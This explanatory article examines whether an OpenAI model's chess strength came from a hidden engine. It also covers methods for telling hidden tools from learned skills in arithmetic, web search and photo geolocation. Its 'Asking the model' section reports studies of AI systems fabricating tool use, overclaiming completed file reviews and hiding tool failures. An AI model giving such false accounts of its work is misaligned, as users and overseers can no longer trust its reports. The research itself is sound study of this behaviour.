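The effect of temperature is hard to explain with a hidden engine, even if OpenAI's software sometimes failed to consult it. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. Counting all games, the model's rating was 1,742 at temperature 0 and 1,519 at 0.8. If the model were only copying an engine's moves, a higher temperature might garble some of them, but most garbled moves would be illegal. The rating also fell, from 1,789 to 1,573, when Acher counted only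 the games without an illegal output. The model was choosing worse moves, as one would expect if its own probabilities determined the choice.

Some of the results fit an engine and a learned ability equally well. Acher began 73 games with ten random moves to produce positions unlike anything in a chess archive. The model then played legally to the end in 71 of them, so it can't have been reciting games from memory. Against an opponent that moved at random, it won 44 of the 45 games that had no illegal output and drew the other.

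The model did much worse when the starting position changed. An early tester who had watched it beat Stockfish tried Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. The model proposed an illegal move on move two, and did so again from other starting positions. Stockfish can play this variant, but a hidden engine that OpenAI had set up only for ordinary chess might have failed in the same way.

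### Positions with an unlikely history

A chess engine chooses a move based on where the pieces stand. The earlier moves hardly matter, apart from a few details such as whether the king has already moved. A language model that plays from PGN has only the list of moves and must work out the position from that.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) used this difference to test whether the model was trying to win or only continuing the text. The puzzles came from the Lichess puzzle database of 3.5 million positions from real games, each with a best line of play. Carlini matched several thousand puzzles to their original games and gave the model the full record of moves up to each puzzle. The model passed only if it found every move.

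Carlini then ran a program that finds a different legal game ending in the same position. These games were absurd: in one, a player gave away the queen to a pawn while trying to turn one of their own pawns into a knight. The model did only half as well when given these games.

The best evidence against an engine is that the model played worse when silly moves had led to the same position. Stockfish would have received the same position both times and played equally well. Carlini suggested that the silly moves may have led the model to predict the moves weak players would make, or that the strange sequence may have kept it from tracking the board accurately. Under either explanation, the text of the earlier moves affected the model's choice of the next one.

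The model also moved its king out in reply to the Bongcloud, a terrible opening, usually played as a joke, in which White moves the king out on the second move. Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once both did this in a game against each other. The model's reply was a likely continuation of the text, but it was one of the worst moves available, and developing its pieces would have been sensible.

Another oddity came from PGN notation, which uses O-O for kingside castling and O-O-O for queenside. When one of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside, the model continued "O-O" with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling. If the program had passed the position to an engine, it would have got back a move for its own side.

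The model's results on individual puzzles were uneven. It solved one rated 2,600 with a queen capture that at first looks like a blunder, but failed another that only required a pawn push. This is weaker evidence against a hidden engine, because a deliberately weakened engine also mixes excellent moves with bad ones.

Carlini had long doubted that language models could keep track of anything like a chessboard. He changed his mind partly because of research on a small model that learned to represent an Othello board.

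### Why newer models played badly

The chat models' poor play gave the engine theory much of its appeal. In Acher's tests, GPT-4 rated only about 1,300, and 30 of its 94 games against Stockfish ended with an illegal output. Nearly all of these outputs were chess moves that broke the rules, rather than resignations or stray comments. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo did worse, with illegal outputs in 28 of 30 games.

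Acher's comparison doesn't establish that training for chat damaged the models' chess, although Acher concluded that it did and called this the first solid evidence of such an effect on a well-defined problem. Acher's post acknowledges that GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were different models, possibly with different training data. They also received different prompts, because the chat models tended to add explanations when given a plain PGN file. Being a completion model was also not enough to play well, since text-davinci-003, an older completion model that had not been through chat training, produced illegal moves in 72 of its 73 games.

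Interest revived in November 2024, when a blogger who writes as Dynomight tested a larger group of models. According to *Rauno's Shortform*, 13 language models played Stockfish on its lowest setting, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that every model got the same instructions to act as a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose the next move.

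Dynomight also helped the models obey the rules. According to a passage quoted by a Hackaday reader, software restricted the open models to legal moves. OpenAI's models had up to ten attempts at each move, and if all ten failed, Dynomight chose a legal move at random. The reader objected that this makes a model that often breaks the rules look better than it is. The objection is fair for most of the 13 models, but it matters little for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which rarely needed the help.

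Dynomight offered four possible explanations, none of which involved an engine. Large models might learn chess in their basic training and lose the skill in the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. OpenAI might have trained this model on more chess games. Differences in network design might matter. Or different kinds of training data might compete, so a model with a smaller share of chess in its data plays worse.

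Some evidence suggested that later training doesn't always destroy the skill. Dynomight found a much smaller gap between the basic and chat versions of other companies' models. One reader of Rauno's post pointed out that the basic models had received a chat-style instruction, which doesn't suit them, so the test may have understated their ability. Hackaday noted that OpenAI's "instruct" models had themselves been extensively tuned on human feedback, and suggested instead that this tuning was why they did better.

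The second post, a week later, largely settled the question by showing that GPT-4o, a chat model, could play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when Dynomight changed the prompt. Willison singles out two changes that helped most. One was adding three examples, each with a list of moves and a legal reply in the right format. The other was having the model repeat the whole game so far before giving its move, which Dynomight called "regurgitation".

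GPT-4o had evidently been able to play all along. Repeating the moves probably helps because the model is again continuing a game record, as a completion model does. Attempts to train gpt-3.5-turbo further on chess fit this explanation, since they worked much better when the game appeared as one block of moves than when it was split into alternating chat messages. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already argued that ChatGPT could play at about 1,000 Elo with the right prompt, at a time when videos of its illegal moves were popular as comedy.

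The engine theory is consistent with GPT-4o's recovery only if OpenAI also put an engine behind GPT-4o and set it to start only when the list of moves appeared in the model's own output. Ordinary ChatGPT users, the people OpenAI would most want to impress, would then hardly ever have seen the engine work.

### What OpenAI has said about its training data

The only relevant document is a December 2023 OpenAI paper about whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. Chess puzzles were one of its tests. According to a passage Willison quotes from the appendix, GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, and "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included".

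This shows that OpenAI had deliberately selected chess games for at least one large model. The researchers also found that, among basic versions of the GPT-4 family without chat training, larger models solved more puzzles before any extra training on them. Learned abilities usually improve with model size, whereas an engine's strength would not depend on the size of the model using it. This evidence comes from OpenAI, the accused party, but it appears in side remarks in a paper on another subject, where the company had little to gain by misleading anyone about chess.

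However, the passage is about GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said which chess games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from. OpenAI may have used the same collection for both models, since it was working on them in the same period, but that is a guess. A reader of Rauno's post guessed that 1% to 4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data were chess games, but gave no source.

The similarity between the 1,800 cut-off and the model's rating of about 1,800 is weak evidence of a link. The cut-off is a minimum, so the typical player in such a collection would be stronger, and the two numbers come from different rating pools.

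The cut-off makes GPT-4's poor results more informative. GPT-4 had plenty of good chess in its training data and still rated only about 1,300 in a chat format, so the data alone did not guarantee good play. The older completion model, text-davinci-003, had a suitable format and still failed. Most likely, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well because it had both a lot of chess in its training and a format in which it could simply continue a game.

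### Comparing the explanations

The table compares four explanations with the main observations. A "special chess component" means a separate neural network, or an extra set of weights, that OpenAI trained on chess and switched on when a game appeared. "Damage from chat training" means that the chat models once played well and lost the skill, or the ability to show it, in later training.

| Observation | Hidden engine | Special chess component | Chess-rich training | Damage from chat training |
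|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,750 Elo, far above the chat models | Fits, if OpenAI weakened the engine | Fits | Fits, but GPT-4 had chess data too | Fits |
| text-davinci-003 fails without chat training | Fits | Fits | Fits, if it saw less chess | Not explained |
| Half the success after implausible moves | Strongly against | Fits, if it reads move lists | Expected | Neutral |
| Joke opening copied, stray comments | Strongly against | Fits, if it learned from human games | Expected | Neutral |
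| "1-0" in lost positions | Against | Fits | Expected | Neutral |
| Weaker legal play at higher temperature | Against | Fits | Expected | Neutral |
| Legal play after ten random moves | Fits | Fits | Fits, if it learned the rules as well as common openings | Neutral |
| GPT-4o recovers with a better prompt | Needs an engine there too | Needs a component there too | Fits | Fits if the skill was hard to reach, not if it was gone |

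Training on a lot of chess explains why the model could play, and chat training helps to explain why rival models couldn't, so the two explanations work best together. The hidden-engine explanation accounts well only for the strength and legality of the model's moves, which first impressed people, and poorly for observations about how the model chose them.

Bayes' rule shows how far one result should shift someone's opinion. It multiplies the probability of each explanation before the test by the probability of the result if that explanation is true, then scales the products so that they add up to one. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose someone initially gives a hidden engine a 30% chance, a special chess component 10%, and ordinary training, with or without damage to the chat models, 60%. They then learn that Carlini's implausible histories halved the model's success.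 They judge that an engine would produce such a result 2% of the time, perhaps through a fault in the software that reads the moves, and that each of the other two explanations would produce it 50% of the time.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden engine | 30% | 2% | 0.006 | 1.7% |
| Special chess component | 10% | 50% | 0.050 | 14% |
| Ordinary training | 60% | 50% | 0.300 | 84% |

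The probability that the model used an engine drops from nearly one in three to about one in sixty. Under the more generous assumption that an engine would produce the result 10% of the time, it would drop to about 8%. The probability of a special component rises from 10% to 14%, because some of the engine's lost probability shifts to it. Ordinary training remains six times as likely as the component. Carlini's test can't distinguish between the two, since a chess network that reads lists of moves would be just as sensitive to their order.

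The joke opening, the stray comments and the false resignations all follow from the single fact that something was continuing the text of a game. Repeating the same calculation for each, as if they were independent, would make the case look stronger than it is.

### A chess add-on is still possible

Some people who accepted that no engine was involved still suspected that chess prompts were handled differently from others. A Hacker News user called derefr suggested that the model might recognise chess notation and pass the game to another language model trained mostly on chess. Or it might switch on a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves on one kind of task. In either case a language model would still produce the moves, so they would still depend on how the user wrote the prompt. derefr thought chess would be a good test of such a system because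 a company could easily measure whether the adapter had switched on at the right time.

This would be hidden routing if software outside the model did the switching and OpenAI told nobody. The outside tests can't rule it out, but nothing suggests that it happened. Another user asked why OpenAI would go to the trouble. derefr conceded that if OpenAI had built automatic adapters in 2023, one would expect to see them in later models. According to derefr, Dynomight objected to the engine theory because such an arrangement would be fragile and everyone at the company would know about it. That objection is weaker here, since many employees could know about adapters in general without knowing that one of the tests involved chess.

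OpenAI could also have trained this one model on extra chess games, perhaps to do well on the chess test in its public collection of tests. The skill would then be in the weights and count as a learned ability, though critics might call that teaching to the test. The same would be true if an engine had played some of the training games, as long as no engine ran when a customer asked for a move.

QUEEN, a recent research model, has a special chess component that its makers disclose. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes how the model joins a small general-purpose language model to a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Extra layers feed the chess network's internal values to the language model while it generates text. QUEEN explains its moves in English and has a rating of 2,697 on a scale based on Lichess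 ratings, close to that of the median grandmaster there.

Most of that strength comes from the chess network. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the chess network alone rates 2,987. Without it, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. QUEEN receives the board position directly, not only a list of moves, so it should also be much less sensitive than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to how a game began. Bhaskar and colleagues could test their model's parts separately because they had built it, but only OpenAI could do the same with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

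### How well language models play now

Chat models were still losing to very weak chess programs in 2025. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* describes how the engineer Robert Caruso set ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot against a chess game for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, that year, and both lost. If OpenAI had a chess engine, it was not using it in ChatGPT.

Many language models struggled to beat an opponent that moves at random. *LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, ranked more than fifty models by their results against such an opponent. In an earlier test of that kind, most models drew most of their games, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, won 47%. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had a much better record against Acher's random opponent, but the set-ups differed. Random moves may also lead a language model to play like a beginner.

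Some failures still have more to do with notation than with chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that 14.4% of the answers from a Claude Opus model weren't properly written moves, compared with 0.07% for GPT-4o and 0.67% for GPT-5 when it did little reasoning. A strong player with poor notation would look weak in any test that counts such answers as losses.

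The leading models have since improved a great deal. Bhaskar and colleagues rate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201 on the same Lichess-based scale as QUEEN. Both are probably stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was, but by less than the difference in ratings, because Lichess ratings tend to be higher than the tournament-style ratings Acher used.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, a continuing contest in which language models play one another. Its ratings are on a separate scale. *Game Arena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro led at chess with 1,325, and xAI's Grok 4 was far behind at 773. The weaker models made more illegal moves as the games went on. In the standard version, all the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the organisers added a version to test how they handled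 others.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-game version of the contest that includes chess. The rating scale sets the weakest model at zero, so the ratings can't be compared with those of human players, and only the gaps between models are meaningful. For example, Gemini 3 Pro leads Grok 4 by 552 points in the *Game Arena* results, which implies, by the Elo formula, that it would score about 96% in a match between them.

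## How can a hidden tool be told from a learned skill by its behaviour?

An outsider can often tell a hidden tool from a learned skill by studying the wrong answers, because a calculator, a search engine and a neural network fail in different ways. Correct answers are less informative. The chess model could have played about as well with an engine as with a learned ability, and only its odd mistakes showed which it was using. Testers have used similar reasoning to study arithmetic, web search and the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. The table lists the main tests.

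| Test | If a tool does the work | If the model uses only its weights | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the errors | Rare, and typical of software, such as rounding | Plausible near misses | Models differ in their habits |
| Make the problems larger | Accuracy stays level | Accuracy falls | Long reasoning or a shortcut can keep it level |
| Change the rules or format | A fixed calculator fails; a code tool copes | Accuracy usually drops | The model may misread the new format |
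| Repeat the question | The same answer each time | Answers may vary | The model may call the tool only sometimes |
| Measure delay and tokens | A short delay, few tokens | Both grow with the working | Busy servers, hidden reasoning |
| Switch the tools off | The skill disappears | The skill remains | The switch may not cover an undisclosed tool |
| Plant a fact that only a tool could find | The fact appears in the answer | The model doesn't know it | The fact may have leaked by another route |
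| Run open weights offline | The skill disappears | The skill remains | The hosted product may differ from the download |

Running the weights offline comes closest to proof. The tester downloads the model, disconnects the computer from the internet and runs only the program that does the network's calculations. Whatever the model can still do is a learned ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders have to rely on the other tests for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But if a small open model can do something offline, it's more plausible that a large closed one learned to do it too.

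### Arithmetic

A calculator that handles whole numbers exactly is as reliable with forty digits as with four. A model that writes digits from its weights can go wrong at each one. If it gets each digit right with probability 1 − p, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all N digits right is

(1 − p)^N.

At 99% accuracy per digit, a four-digit answer is correct 96% of the time, but a 40-digit answer only about 67% of the time (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, apply the formula to the steps of the calculation instead of to the digits of the answer, which gives a faster decline. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications. At 99% accuracy for each one, the whole calculation would be correct less than 2% of the time.

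GPT-4's accuracy fell faster than even this version of the formula predicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and 4% of four-digit ones. A three-digit multiplication takes nine single-digit products and a four-digit one takes sixteen, so with a fixed error rate per product, GPT-4 would have got about 39% of the four-digit problems right. Either each step became less reliable as the problem grew, or the model was not working in such steps.

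Newer models fail only on harder problems. Balter and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 dropped to about 50% on problems slightly harder than four digits by four. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in the original test. Long written working explains this better than a calculator would, though the scores alone would fit either. The model took more than an hour over each format, while the others took minutes, and it produced at least ten times as many tokens. When Balter and colleagues extended the test, it began to make mistakes at around ten digits by ten. A calculator would have been quick and would not have made those mistakes.

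The amount of reasoning a model does can affect its score more than the choice of model. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication at its maximum reasoning setting and 14.2% at its minimum. Multiplication requires the model to keep earlier results while it works out later digits, which it can do by writing them down. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes small models with two to twelve layers that, after standard training, got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right.

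*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models can multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time without written reasoning, but that the leading models could not do the same with five-digit numbers. If a product repeatedly returns exact answers to ten-digit multiplications almost at once, and the bill shows no reasoning tokens, a calculator is therefore the most likely explanation. Delay alone is harder to interpret because servers are sometimes busy, so it helps to time problems of several sizes. A calculator call adds roughly the same delay to each, while the written working for ten digits by ten is several times as long as for four by four.

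Accuracy that stays level as problems get longer can also come from a shortcut. Patil and colleagues asked models to add up many copies of the same number. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right every time, even with 300 copies, because it turned the sum into a multiplication. Llama 3 8B began to fail at 25 copies. A sudden drop in accuracy doesn't point to a tool's built-in limit either. GPT-4o Mini solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five.

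#### What the mistakes look like

The last digit of a multiplication answer is the easiest for a person to check, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Language models often have more trouble with it than with the first digit, which reflects the rough size of the answer. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports this and adds that models have particular trouble with the middle digits. An answer with roughly the right size but the wrong last digit is therefore a sign that no working calculator produced it.

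When Qwen3.5-2B, one of the small models that Bolton and colleagues tested, got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against 44.4% for random wrong digits. If the right digit was 6, for example, the model might write 4 or 8, but seldom 5 or 7. No ordinary calculator fault would produce this pattern. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show it, so its absence doesn't show whether a model used a tool. In tests of the Qwen2.5 family, *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that the larger models were more often off by an exact multiple of ten, up to 100, as people are when they slip in long multiplication.

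A chatbot whose long products always went wrong after the sixteenth digit would very probably be using software that rounds large numbers. JavaScript's ordinary numbers, for example, hold only about sixteen significant digits. This rounding affected the answer key of an informal test by a programmer, sanand0 (2025), who asked dozens of models to multiply pairs of numbers in *LLM Mental Math*. The hardest question was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The exact product is 121,932,631,112,635,269, but JavaScript prints it with 260 at the end instead of 269, and the key had the same error. No model passed that question in May 2025. After sanand0 corrected the key in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got every question right five times. Models have certainly improved, but the old key would have marked an exact answer to the hardest question wrong, and sanand0 did not retest the older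 models.

Repeating a question is another easy check. The calculator website Omni Calculator put 500 everyday problems to four leading AI products and found that the same question could get different answers, whereas a calculator's answer never changes. The site has an interest in that comparison, but anyone can repeat the test. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a model set to temperature 0 will usually repeat its mistakes.

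#### Changing the format or the rules

Once a model has read the numbers correctly, a calculator gives the same result whether the user typed, spoke or photographed them. Balter and colleagues gave models 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where the model allowed it, as audio. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. But Grok 4.20's accuracy fell to 50% at about three digits by four for pictures of number words, compared with slightly beyond four by four for typed numerals. GPT-5.4 also did worse with pictures of words. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, so steady results across formats don't prove that a model has a calculator.

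Testers can also change the rules, for example by asking for multiplication in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and "10" means seven. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve 6% of such problems with three-digit numbers and 74% with four-digit numbers. A simple calculator built for base 10 couldn't solve any of them, while a Python program would solve them at either length. Accuracy that falls steeply but not to zero suggests that the model is using a skill stored in its weights. Total failure, like the chess model's at a variant with shuffled pieces, could come from either a rigid tool or an unpractised model.

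#### Which products have a calculator

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all now run code. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*). Coding products such as Codex, Claude Code and xAI's Grok Build work by running commands on a computer, so they can run calculations at any time.

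A developer can test the model alone by sending the question through the API with no tools listed. If the model can no longer do the task, a tool was probably responsible. If it still can, the company could in theory be running undisclosed software on its own servers, so the size of the problems and the pattern of errors are better evidence. The comparison is also imperfect because the app and the API may use different models or instructions.

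### Web search

A model can't have learned about an event that took place after its training ended, so a correct and detailed answer about one must draw on something else. That may be a search engine, but the company may also have put recent facts in the system prompt or updated the model without changing its name. The model may also guess, which is easy for the winner of a match between two teams and hard for the exact attendance.

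An invented word rules out guessing and can show which search engine supplied the answer. In July 2025 Abhishek Iyer, a web developer and former Google employee, made up a word and a definition and put them on a page that no other page linked to. He submitted the page only to Google, through its Search Console service. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reports that ChatGPT had information from the page almost as soon as Google had indexed it. According to Practical Ecommerce, ChatGPT's definition matched the page word for word, while Iyer's searches for the term on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex found nothing.

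That last check was necessary because OpenAI had already acknowledged using outside search companies, and people expected Microsoft's Bing to be the source. Solis reported a similar result in *Confirmed*, using a new page on her own website. Bing had not indexed the page, and ChatGPT's text matched the snippet in Google's results. When she asked where the text came from, ChatGPT said only that it had found "a cached snippet via web search". In *ChatGPT Is Using Google Search*, McKenzie repeated Iyer's experiment with another invented term and reached the same conclusion.

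Keeping a page exclusive to one search engine is difficult. In *What Happens When You Launch a Website Without Google or Bing?*, Yesilyurt (2025) announced a new site only through IndexNow, a service that notifies some search engines of new pages. No pages had been indexed after three days, but Google later had three and Bing one. A tester therefore has to check the other search engines when asking the question, not just when the page goes up.

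The experiments showed that Google's results were reaching ChatGPT, but not how. The trade site Search Engine World at first suspected Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to its article *We Have A new Chapter in the Saga of OpenAI Using Google*. That explanation fits Iyer's result poorly, since an archive is unlikely to find an unlinked page and pass it on almost immediately.

In August 2025, the technology news outlet The Information published a more direct explanation in *OpenAI Is Challenging Google—While Using Its Search Data*. Citing two people with knowledge of the matter, it reported that OpenAI had been using Google results from SerpApi, a company that scrapes them (copies them automatically) and sells the data. Palazzolo's follow-up, *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity*, names OpenAI among SerpApi's customers. SerpApi had listed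 OpenAI as a customer on its website as late as May 2024 and then removed the name, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025).

ChatGPT used Google's results for only some of its searches. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT’s answers came from Google Search after all* describes their use for current topics such as news, sport and finance. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, found that 83% of the pages ChatGPT chose did not appear in Google's results for the same queries. This is what one would expect if Google were one of several sources, although some people took it as a rebuttal. ChatGPT's use of a page that only Google had is still evidence that it drew on Google.

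OpenAI's public answer is in its help pages, which mention Bing and other providers. This neither confirms nor rules out a reseller of Google's results. OpenAI never hid that ChatGPT uses search, but if The Information is right, it did not name a supplier whose data came from its main competitor. The planted pages are good evidence that Google's results were involved in July 2025. The link to SerpApi rests on the unnamed sources and the old customer list.

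### Finding where a photograph was taken

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, users found that it could often work out where they had taken a photograph. It might have learned to recognise plants, buildings and road signs. Or it might have read the GPS coordinates that many cameras store in the image file's EXIF metadata, searched the web, or known roughly where the user lived.

Sam Patterson is a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people locate street-level photographs. He played five rounds against o3, which named the right country every time and narrowly won on points. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* describes how Patterson also tested the EXIF explanation by giving o3 images with fake coordinates and reminding it that it could read them with Python. It detected that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok while the picture showed coffee country in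 the Andes, and it ignored them. Planting fake coordinates is a better control than deleting the real ones, because a model that relied on coordinates would have given a specific wrong answer.

The fake coordinates did not rule out web search. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Patterson credits o3's success to visual reasoning and "on-the-fly web sleuthing". The match therefore compared a person with the product, including its tools.

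It is easier to overlook that a model may have been given the user's location. On Hacker News, in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and entertaining*, Patterson wrote that o3 had named the exact trailhead in a local photo and that, when he asked how, its answer mentioned that he lived nearby. He then tried old holiday pictures from Europe and the Americas, and it did as well as a professional player or better. Google's Gemini app likewise referred to Willison's "current location context" of El Granada, California. When he sent the photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro through the API, it confidently named a restaurant in the wrong town. The comparison shows how much the app's extra information could help, though one photo isn't enough to judge the model's ability.

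Testers can also tell the model not to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reproduces a long prompt that tells the model not to use metadata or the user's IP address, and that none of the pictures come from the user's home town. This is weaker than removing the information, because the tester has to trust the model to obey. According to the prompt, the model also tends to hallucinate having checked satellite images.

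Even the visual part of the task involved software. Willison watched o3 crop and enlarge one photo 25 times, and he suspected this helped because the model sees images at low resolution. Recognising the scene would still be a learned ability, but the close-up views came from a tool. A test of the model alone would use the API with no tools enabled, and the photos would be unpublished, stripped of their metadata and taken far from the tester's home.

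Comparing products is less conclusive. The Global Investigative Journalism Network published an account of tests by the investigative group Bellingcat, in which Google's AI Mode, a search product, was the only product tested that recognised a beach as Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Two versions of GPT-5 placed it in France. AI Mode also did better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research, although a version of Gemini 2.5 powered both. Better searching or a difference between the two versions of the model might explain this.

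### Asking the model

Asking the model whether it used a tool is the simplest test, but the answer is unreliable. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published a study of a pre-release version of o3 that had no way to run code but claimed to have run Python programs, in some cases on a laptop outside ChatGPT. O'Brien and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and elaborately defends them when the user objects. Transluce suggested that one cause was that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it made up a plausible account when asked how it had reached an answer. In the informal multiplication test, DeepSeek V3 similarly claimed to have checked its result with a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist.

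The problem is older than o3. O'Brien and colleagues studied public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assistant's published source code shows that it had no web access, file uploads or code tool. They found 450 programming conversations in which the user appeared to assume that it had such an ability. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these, and in some others it pretended to comply. Among the most common requests, it refused least often when a result was easiest to fake.

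Newer models that do have tools still often give false accounts of their work. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues had twelve models review collections of files and logged which files each model opened. The models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the model either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. The researchers counted a file as opened if the model had seen a single distinctive line of it, so the true shortfall was probably larger.

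Sometimes the surrounding software contributes to a model's false account of using a tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of runs that ended in a wrong answer, depending on the model. In nearly all the cases from commercial models where no tool had run, the model had written its tool request and its final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before the tool could start. The same model could behave quite differently with different software.

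The way a tool fails also affects whether a model replies honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) forced models to call tools that returned nothing usable. When the tool reported an error, none of the replies were dishonest. When it reported success but returned an unusable value, such as one that was empty, corrupted or outdated, up to 45.3% were dishonest. Across all kinds of failure, the share was 14.1%.

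Models seem more likely to hide a tool failure when the user presses them for an answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a tool failure and found that 22.8% of the replies still claimed success. In the first three models tested, such claims were close to zero when the request was neutral and reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. The tasks also differed, so the pressure may not explain the whole gap. Requiring every reply to state its status, evidence, limitations and next step cut the overall rate to 0.8%. It is therefore better to ask a chatbot neutrally whether it used a tool and to request the evidence, though the reply still needs to be checked against a log.

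Changing what the tool returns gives much better evidence than asking the model. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers corrupted the results of web searches, code and helper models. The agents often adopted the false content, even on questions they had answered correctly without tools. Some noted in their reasoning that the result looked wrong, then passed it on to the user without a warning. If an answer changes when only the tool's output has changed, it depended on the tool, whatever the model claims. An outsider can seldom tamper with a company's tools, but Iyer needed only to publish a web page, which anyone can do.

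## What can be shown by looking inside a model?

Running a downloaded model offline shows that its skills come from its weights. Researchers who study the numbers inside the model can sometimes also show how it arrives at an answer. They have found a representation of the board in small chess models and parts that add numbers in several language models. But this work covers one model at a time, and outsiders can't do it on closed models.

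### Why an offline model has nothing to call

An open-weights model is a file of numbers, and a separate program does the calculations with them. The model may write a tool call if it learned to in training, but nothing on the computer will act on it unless the program comes with tools. Some of these programs do, so a cautious tester would check.

A model's weights can produce behaviour that resembles a chess engine's search. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion weights and released them with the data. After training on worked examples, the models write out several ways the game might continue before choosing a move, although the researchers deliberately attached no search program.

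### A chessboard inside a chess model

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two models, with 25 million and 50 million weights, trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models received only the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next character. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, rated at roughly 1,300. Karvonen checked 100 of its games and found that, by the tenth turn, each differed from every game in the training data, so the model wasn't reciting memorized games.

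To play legally, it presumably had to keep track of the pieces. Karvonen looked for the board with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. As the model processes a game, each layer produces 512 numbers, called activations. For each square and layer, the probe calculates

P = softmax(A · W),

where A is the list of activations and W is a table of weights that Karvonen trained separately, leaving the chess model unchanged. P gives the probabilities of the square's 13 possible contents: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour.

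The best probe got 99.6% of squares right in games that neither it nor the model had trained on, or about one wrong square in every four boards. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might work out the position from the moves by itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the model. The best probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, got 74.7%. It could score that high because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. The evidence that the model learned to represent the board is therefore the gap between the two scores.

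The same issue affects earlier work on Othello, a game in which players turn over each other's discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of an Othello board one can predict from simple facts about the moves, such as who last played on a square, without working out any of the flips. Only accuracy above that level counts as evidence that the model tracks the flips. The paper concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest when the probe labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Karvonen's chess probes also labelled pieces relative to the player about to move.

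#### Editing the board

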